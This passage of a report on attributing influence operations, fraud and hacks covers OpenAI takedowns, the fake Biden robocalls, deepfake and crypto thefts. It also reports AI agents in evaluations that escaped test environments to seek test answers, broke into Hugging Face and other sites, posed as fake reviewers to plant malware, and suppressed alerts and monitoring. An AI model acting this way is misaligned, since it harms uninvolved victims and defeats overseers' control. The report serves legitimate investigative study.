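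Operators can also move work to other models, so an AI company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

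### Reach is a separate question

Researchers often use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, to describe how far an operation spread. A Category One operation stays on a single platform and never spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI placed the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three because it was active on several platforms and there were some signs that real audiences had picked up its activity. Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI rated Category Five. Its fakes had provoked fact-checks and official denials, including one from the Bolivian government after a false recording about water cuts in La Paz.

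An operation can earn a high rating even when investigators know little about who ran it. OpenAI disrupted an Iranian operation at the same time as Dark Clark. Its operators placed almost 100 articles under seven false names, which earned a Category Four rating. They also wrote batches of social media comments, which earned only Category Two. The ratings differed because the articles and comments were distributed differently. OpenAI thought the operators might be a commercial firm working for hire but could not identify them, and investigators cannot determine the client from either rating.

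The quality of the AI's writing may not explain much of a post's reach. OpenAI has seen some posts from one batch get tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, apparently because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular.

### When the accuser has a stake

In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned a group of accounts, likely from China, that generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The users posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI is itself a party to this debate, since it needs data centres and many Americans object to them because of their effect on electricity prices.

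OpenAI judged that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and uploaded work reports on how to build believable accounts and avoid detection by Facebook. The best sign of a connection to the Chinese state is that the same accounts also tried to generate insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, and other Chinese political commentators. Complaints about power bills could come from ordinary Americans, but very few of them would also target Chinese dissidents.

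The report also covers a second group, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Those users wrote like people in China's public security system, and one called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a website. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. It linked them to X accounts that said ChatGPT users' data had leaked, a claim OpenAI called entirely false. None of those X accounts had posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the link on their public behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the second group's posts, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within hours.

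An outsider could check some of this. The report reproduces posts and hashtags from X, and anyone who found the accounts before X suspended them could have compared their creation dates and reposts. But an outsider could not confirm that a particular ChatGPT user had written the comic strips. OpenAI did not name the technology company or its clients, or explain what evidence pointed to provincial governments. X could use its own records to test whether the accounts were connected, and an independent researcher with access to the prompts could test the rest.

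OpenAI's interest is plain from its report, where it calls data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Pamment and Smith had already warned that commercial concerns can affect a company's decision to attribute. In this case, the attribution could make a local campaigner against a data centre look like a tool of Beijing. But OpenAI also published findings that weaken the more alarming reading, which it would have had reason to leave out if it wanted only to discredit its opponents. It described the public's concerns as legitimate, found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity, and rated the second campaign Category One.

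The evidence supports the claim that some people in China, probably contractors, tried to exploit the argument, but not that China created the opposition or had much effect on it. The operators posted links to real news stories about real prices, so sharing the same story does not make a resident more suspect.

### How governments word it

Governments have political interests too, and they usually publish less of their evidence. Pamment and Smith point to the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, in which officials blacked out 46% of the section on influence operations. Such redactions can make a strong case look weak. Diplomacy can also change a report's wording, as in 2020, when the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid disinformation after pressure from Beijing.

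France has been more open. VIGINUM, a government agency that monitors foreign interference online, published a technical report in May 2025 on Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos and fake news sites. The agency analysed 77 of the operation's campaigns, described how the stories spread from throwaway accounts to larger ones, and identified people and organisations in Russia that it believed were involved, including a suspected military intelligence officer. Readers can check much of the report against public posts, but they cannot see the prompts in an AI provider's records.

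Although VIGINUM listed names, it formally concluded only that Storm-1516 met the criteria for foreign digital interference. Under French law, that category requires the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or a foreign non-state body, so VIGINUM did not have to prove that anyone in the Russian government had ordered each campaign.

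## Attributing fraud through calls, accounts and payments

A fraudster has to reach the victim and then collect the money. Both steps leave records with telephone carriers, messaging services, banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and investigators usually find the fraudsters through those records. Evidence about AI helps explain how the deception worked and occasionally leads investigators to another witness or account.

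### Tracing the New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which what sounded like President Biden told them to save their vote for November. The calls used a false voice and a false number, both common in telephone fraud, although they took nobody's money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, gives the fullest account of the investigation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

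The number on the voters' screens was a false lead. It belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot and so had no reason to tell his supporters to stay at home. Callers can display almost any number, which is known as spoofing. The former chair received eleven calls from strangers that evening and reported the matter to the state attorney general the next morning.

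Pindrop, a voice-security company, concluded that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' speech software. Anyone could use that software through a website, so investigators could not tell from the voice who had made the recording.

The calls themselves were more useful. Whatever number a caller displays, each carrier knows which company handed it the call. Investigators can therefore start with a recipient's carrier and work backwards, one company at a time. In the United States an industry consortium, the Industry Traceback Group, does this work. The trail had four steps:

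1. The group found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle a number of the calls.
2. Lingo identified Life Corporation as the company that had sent it the calls.
3. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment to send them.
4. Voice Broadcasting had sent them for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

According to the FCC, the traceback group answered on 31 January and Life on 7 February, so the agency apparently had Kramer's name within three weeks of the calls. On 23 February a New Orleans street magician said publicly that he had made the recording for Kramer. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

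Subpoenaed emails showed that Kramer sent the magician a script on the morning of 20 January and had two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. He gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of voters, the time to call and the number to display, and the company placed 9,581 calls. When the news broke, he told the magician that the spoofed number made the calls untraceable. But spoofing changes only the number the recipient sees, so it did not affect the carriers' records.

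Kramer's father, who handled such payments for his son, paid the magician's $150 fee. An investigator with only the payment record might have suspected the father instead.

Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, so there was also a question of whether someone had sponsored the calls. Kramer said he had not acted for anyone else, and NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. The emails show Kramer giving the instructions, and there is no published evidence that they came from anyone else.

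### Why Kramer was acquitted

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a law against knowingly sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The law applies whether the voice is human or cloned, though the FCC said cloning could be further evidence of intent. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. It also proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled for $1 million and promised to check its customers more thoroughly.

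In the state's criminal case, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he admitted at trial that he had arranged the calls. The defence argued that the voter-suppression law did not cover this primary, which the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned and which Kramer called a meaningless straw poll. Against the impersonation counts, it argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

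Ramer infers that the jurors accepted the legal arguments. They may also have doubted Kramer's intent. Either way, better tracing would not have helped the prosecutors, because nobody disputed who had sent the calls. The prosecutors also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that his conduct met the definition of each crime.

A civil court later ruled against him. The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting organisation, and three voters who had received the call had sued Kramer and the three companies. A magistrate judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the acquittal did not block these claims, because they came under different laws and the plaintiffs had to show only that their case was more likely true than not. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the law also forbids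 attempts to intimidate voters. The magistrate calculated $2,500 in damages for each voter and tripled it because Kramer had acted knowingly.

In November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the resulting $22,500. According to the League of Women Voters, it ruled for the plaintiffs on all four claims and permanently barred him from similar calls in any US election. The ruling is a weaker precedent because Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the factual allegations as conceded and never heard the arguments he had made to the jury. The three companies had already settled, and the League reports that Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged in their settlement that the call could have intimidated voters.

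Kramer has said he will pay neither the damages nor the fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling makes it easier for him to refuse the fine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), nobody has to pay an FCC fine of this kind until the Justice Department has won a jury trial, in which the FCC's factual findings carry no weight. The case concerned telephone companies, but the FCC fined Kramer under the same procedure. The department has five years from the date of a fine to sue, so it has until September 2029 to sue Kramer.

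### Mule accounts and the Arup fraud

When a victim pays by bank transfer, the first account usually belongs to a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Some mules know the money is stolen, while others have answered an advertisement for a "payments assistant" or sold their login details. The bank can tell police who opened the account, which devices logged in and where the money went next, but it cannot see what happened to the money at the next bank. Police have to ask each bank in turn, sometimes in several countries, while the money may move within minutes.

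Suppose a firm sends $60,000 to a mule account that already holds $20,000 from another victim, and the mule sends $60,000 on to a third account. If the first money in is the first out, $40,000 of that transfer was the firm's. If each payment draws on both victims' money in proportion, $45,000 was. The choice of rule affects how much each victim gets back, but an investigator may care more about the other victim, whose case might include a phone number or a careless message that the firm's case lacks.

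An account can also be in a victim's name. Frkoo, the French-speaking criminal with the imitation police domain, sold stolen card records with the cardholders' full personal details. Anthropic reports that his platform also held about 400,000 customer records from a telecoms company, including bank account numbers. Buyers of such data can impersonate the victims to pay for things or try to pass an identity check.

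The money in the best-known deepfake payment fraud went to ordinary bank accounts. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers, totaling about $25 million, to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

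Hong Kong police soon knew how the deception worked and which accounts had received the money. They had announced no arrests when Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, and no suspect appears to have been publicly named since. The police may know more than they have published. But finding the accounts won't be enough to identify the fraudsters if the account holders were money mules, and the faces on the call don't help because they were copies of real employees who had nothing to do with the fraud.

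### Following money on a blockchain

Cryptocurrency is in some ways easier to trace. Most blockchains are public ledgers that show anyone which address sent how much to which other address, and when, but they don't name the people who control those addresses.

Analysts start by grouping addresses. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer normally needs the secret key to each, so analysts treat those addresses as one owner's wallet. The rule fails when a service combines strangers' payments. It is also little use on Ethereum, where a payment normally comes from a single address, so analysts there rely more on timing, amounts and habits.

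Thieves often swap one cryptocurrency for another on a different blockchain to make the money harder to trace. An analyst can look for a payment of the same value, minus the fee, on the second blockchain a few moments later. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, investigators can ask for the account holder's name, which may again be a mule's.

To connect a wallet with a particular group, analysts need further evidence, such as a link to an earlier theft or evidence from the break-in. American and Japanese investigators had both kinds when they attributed the 2024 theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The Record reports that they traced the attack from a wallet-software company to a DMM employee's transaction request, which the attackers altered, and traced the money to wallets that TraderTraitor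 controlled.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) reports that most of it left within about 20 minutes. By the next day TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for companies and governments, had attributed the theft to the North Korean group TraderTraitor, citing evidence from on and off the blockchain. Chainalysis, a rival company, published its own tracing in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). On 31 October the FBI stated flatly that North Korea was responsible, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

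The FBI also published the addresses that held the stolen money. Companies could use the list to block payments, and anyone could use it to trace the money, but outsiders cannot use it to check who held the keys to those addresses.

The evidence from Binance's own systems was harder to interpret. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) points to a compromise of the systems that approve withdrawals from the exchange's online wallets. Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop, then found further points of entry. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance's chief executive as saying that the attackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces as they went.

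North Korea's record makes the attribution more plausible. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. Chainalysis's estimate that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks is poor evidence about Binance, because it may already count that theft as North Korean. Chainalysis published the estimate after the theft, which, if included, would make up nearly half of Chainalysis's total of just over $13 billion for suspected North Korean hacks since 2021.

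The way stolen money moves is also weaker evidence of who stole it than it appears. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. People who think they are watching North Koreans on the blockchain may therefore be watching the launderers. Chainalysis's investigator, by contrast, described the automated laundering as TraderTraitor's own. If Barnhart is right, two thefts with similar laundering might have only the launderer in common, and evidence from before the handover deserves more weight.

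With the FBI and two tracing companies in agreement, the attribution to North Korea is probably right, though they may have shared evidence.

AI's role in the theft is a separate dispute. Within days, the tracing company Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. That pace is too fast for a person working by hand but not for an ordinary script. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the laundering was probably automated under human supervision, not carried out by an AI agent.

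The better evidence of AI use concerns the break-in. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that month that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. The interviews are stronger evidence of who was responsible than the hijacking is, because North Korean hackers have posed as recruiters before, while any capable intruder might have hijacked the tool.

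AI was central to the Arup fraud, and nobody has publicly identified the culprits. In the Binance case, the FBI named a culprit within two days, but weeks later the importance of AI was still in dispute.

### Inside a scam centre

Many online frauds come from scam centres, where large numbers of workers write to victims from scripts. A victim sees a chat name and perhaps an account number, while an AI provider whose tools the centre uses may see the centre's office paperwork.

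An operation that OpenAI calls Date Bait very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. Advertisements for a dating service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot used a link with a tracking code to send each man to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT to continue the conversation. A "mentor" then talked him into paying for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last.

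The operators also used ChatGPT to run the business. They tracked the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Chinese-speaking supervisors used it to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers. One user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Daily reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment.

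These records are good evidence of a hierarchy and of who did what within it, but weaker evidence of how much the centre earned. The daily reports suggest hundreds of simultaneous targets and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures. Police could test them by matching entries in the reports with victims' bank transfers. A match would also connect a named victim to a particular team.

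A second operation, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They sometimes used the same false lawyer at several firms, which helps link the firms to each other. They also asked victims for screenshots of their cryptocurrency payments as proof. A victim who kept such a screenshot may have a transaction number or a wallet address, which is enough for a tracing company to start work. OpenAI is not the only source for the scam's existence, because the FBI and one of the real law firms that the operators impersonated had also issued warnings about it.

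OpenAI did not name the owners of either centre, but said both operations fitted public reporting on Chinese-led scam centres in Cambodia. The supervisors' use of Chinese is consistent with that reporting, but they could be hired managers rather than owners.

The person using a scam account may have been forced to do so. In 2025 Amnesty International documented trafficking, forced labour and torture in Cambodian scam compounds, where guards prevented people from leaving. A forced worker can leave the same traces as a willing fraudster, including the account, the working hours and the messages to victims. The user who wrote "scammer" on a tax question may also have had little choice about the job. Investigators should describe what an account did before they call its user a criminal, and look for signs of coercion such as confiscated passports, debts to the employer or threats from a supervisor.

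Other records are more likely to lead to the organiser. The dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated sold its apps through Apple and Google, which need a developer's details to pay out the earnings. Date Bait didn't sell through an app store, but one of its accounts was an API account, used by the software that ran the automated part of the scam. Someone who controlled a budget presumably set up that account, so its payment records are a better place to start than a worker's ChatGPT login. Investigators can also trace the "kill" payments through the mules to wherever the money ended up.

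## When an AI agent attacks without being told to

Investigators normally expect to find somebody who wanted the attack to happen. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The models left the test environment to look for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. The two companies didn't work out that OpenAI's models were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

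The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that no malicious person appears to have started this intrusion and nobody directed it step by step. When people attack through agents, as in GTG-1002, someone has at least chosen the target.

### What the victim knew

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Investigators had a log of more than 17,000 actions across many short-lived computing environments. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, apparently using software designed for security research. The company had hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

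Hugging Face therefore knew that the attacker had used AI, but not which model or who was running it. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both suggestions were wrong, because the attacker was an AI developer's own unreleased model. Hugging Face had not considered that possibility, which is understandable, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind.

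Looking for a motive would not have helped much, because the agents copied internal data and private code, which a spy, a criminal or a rival company might also want.

### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI had already received warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June to unusual activity in its research network. They traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut the service down. Hacking tests resumed two days later. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

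Another alert came on 19 July, and at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same third-party account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

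OpenAI concluded from the two credentials only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. This caution was sensible because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, but on its own it might have meant that the attacker had also broken into OpenAI or had planted the name. The shared storage account is harder to explain any other way, and the three matches together leave little doubt.

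Neither company could have established all this alone. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done in its network, but only OpenAI's records could show which models they used. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, carried out some of it. OpenAI could see that its agents had Hugging Face credentials, but it needed Hugging Face to confirm that these matched a real break-in.

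When OpenAI learned of the attack has since become a legal issue. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert and inquiry led to the discovery. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI found the misbehaving agents itself but needed Hugging Face's answer to connect them to the breach. No independent investigator has published a check of how OpenAI discovered the attack. The non-profit Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, but its assessment did not cover OpenAI's investigation.

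### When the investigator's model refuses

Hugging Face first tried using hosted AI models to help read the log. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on Hugging Face's own computers. With it they did in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

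Hugging Face's investigators ran into safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the attacking agents. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost, but it published its findings three days after the attack ended, so the delay can't have been very long. A small company without the hardware or staff to run a large model might have had to read the log by hand.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, and does not want providers to drop their safeguards. Providers could hardly lift those safeguards for everyone who claims to be investigating an attack, since the GTG-1002 operators also claimed to work for security companies. Providers would need another way to verify investigators, preferably before an emergency.

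### Who there is to name

If nobody intended the attack, an investigator can still establish four things:

- the model that chose the actions;
- the operator, who started the agents and gave them their task;
- the developer, who trained the model;
- the owners of the accounts and machines that the agents used along the way.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed and operated the agents. They launched much of the attack from a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had carelessly left open to anyone. An investigator who traced the traffic back one step would have reached that customer, who had no part in the attack.

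The operator and the developer can also be different organisations. The programmer Willison (2026) describes tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in late July, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts.

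In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of its code. The attempt failed, and someone publicly warned that the code was malware. An investigator looking at those accounts would have had good reason to suspect a human fraudster. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute had chosen the task, given the agent internet access and left out filters, so naming only Anthropic would be a poor answer to who was responsible.

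### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Irregular, an outside testing company, had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* covers the Meta case, and Willison covers Google's.

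| Developer of the model | Who ran or hosted the test | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of other services | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and the companies compared evidence |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular | Three organisations | Anthropic searched its records |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | Irregular told Meta |
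| Google | Irregular | Three companies | Google knew by July and confirmed it in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Open-source maintainers and others | The institute published a report |

Anthropic could reach only two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed the attack. Without Anthropic's review, there might never have been an investigation.

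The choice of victims is usually a good clue to motive, but in these cases it would have misled investigators looking for someone with a reason to attack these companies. Claude attacked one company because it shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package, which was automatically installed by a scanner at a security company Claude had never heard of.

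According to 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, Anthropic later found another incident, which dated from January, so its first review had either missed it or not covered it.

Some victims had noticed an attack without realising that an AI developer was behind it. In May, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, in which someone published hundreds of malicious packages. In September, according to Willison, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed a May attack on RubyGems, apparently the same one, to OpenAI's agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also found activity by OpenAI's agents once it looked, so the published cases are a minimum.

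### Why hacking law fits badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that such laws assume a human intended the break-in. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the agents' break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening.

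The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If an employee breaks into a computer for the company, prosecutors can often treat the employee's intent as the company's, but they have no established way to do that with an AI agent. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current act for a charge in these cases.

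Lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr think a case is more plausible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision against recklessly causing damage, and argue that it might be reckless to test a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and some connection to the outside world. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to show that the access was intentional.

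They also cite the 1991 appeal in *United States v. Morris*, in which a court upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a program that spread from computer to computer without further instructions. But Morris released the program on purpose and had designed it to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in the test environment.

Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, told Johnson that after several such incidents a developer can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do. This argument gets stronger with each new incident, so it is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, which came early. But a developer that knows its agents sometimes break out doesn't necessarily know that they are entering a particular computer without permission. Knowing only the general risk sounds more like recklessness or negligence than intent.

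Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Mills reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges.

A civil case faces a similar difficulty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's hacking law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A state law in force since January prevents defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiffs must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission", as the hacking law requires. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according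 to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on different grounds, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. The state can instead argue that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety.

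According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company ignored clear signs before the Hugging Face attack and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the claim about other labs, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people. They may also help the state argue that the risk was foreseeable, though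 most came after the Hugging Face attack.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. The order would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties would.

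As in the trial over the fake Biden calls, nobody disputes who did it, only what OpenAI knew beforehand. Some of the best evidence is in OpenAI's own technical report, which describes the decision in June to let the test continue. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Google had already chosen not to publicise its incidents, on the grounds that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

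### Identifiers and logs for agents

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that lets the recipient find out who operates the agent. The operator would sign the label, much as AI companies sign Content Credentials. A website that noticed an attack could look up the operator and ask it to stop the agent. If the agents' requests in July had carried such labels, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI up to a week before the two companies matched their evidence.

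But these agents worked through other people's accounts and an open service at Modal. A label on traffic leaving OpenAI would have disappeared there unless the service passed it on. The operator's own network equipment would also have to add the label, because the agent that invented a reviewer in the UK tests might well have left it off. An agent that steals credentials might also steal another operator's signing key, which would make the wrong company look responsible.

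Activity logs are useful once the victim has found the right company to ask. A good log would record the model version, the task, each command and its time, and every outside address the agent contacted. Logs can make incidents quick to find. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three recent incidents by the next day, although nobody had looked at the records of the earliest one, which had existed since April.

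Agents must also be unable to change the logs. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Because logs may contain a victim's passwords or a customer's private work, outsiders should not be able to search them freely.

A malicious operator would not adopt these measures. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, leave off the label and delete the logs. A missing label would therefore reveal little, since the agent might belong to a criminal or to a laboratory that had not joined the scheme. A valid label would show the victim whom to call, and could spare the police a search for a criminal who doesn't exist. Websites could also turn away unlabelled agents, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and an attacker's agent can pretend to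 be a person.

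## Stating how sure the attribution is

Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a certain group carried out an attack at 70%. One has six months of server logs, and the other has a file name and a guess about motive. They agree on the likelihood, or how probable the conclusion is, but the first analyst should have more confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. A ministry considering an accusation needs to know both, since one new fact could easily turn the second analyst's 70% into 30%.

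### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets the UK government's standards for this work. Both scales attach number ranges to ordinary words:

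| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
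| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British probability scales are mostly similar, but a 42% chance that a state sponsored an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and an exactly even chance falls into one of them.

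PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and "55%" would look too precise. It also warns against words like "might", because analysts can use them to hint at a judgement without making one. PHIA says analysts who use other probability wording should explain what they mean by it.

Confidence is harder to standardise. ODNI lets analysts base it on their sources, reasoning and understanding of the topic, but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". PHIA's analysts choose among the same three ratings based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state what is still uncertain and, where they can, what would raise their confidence.

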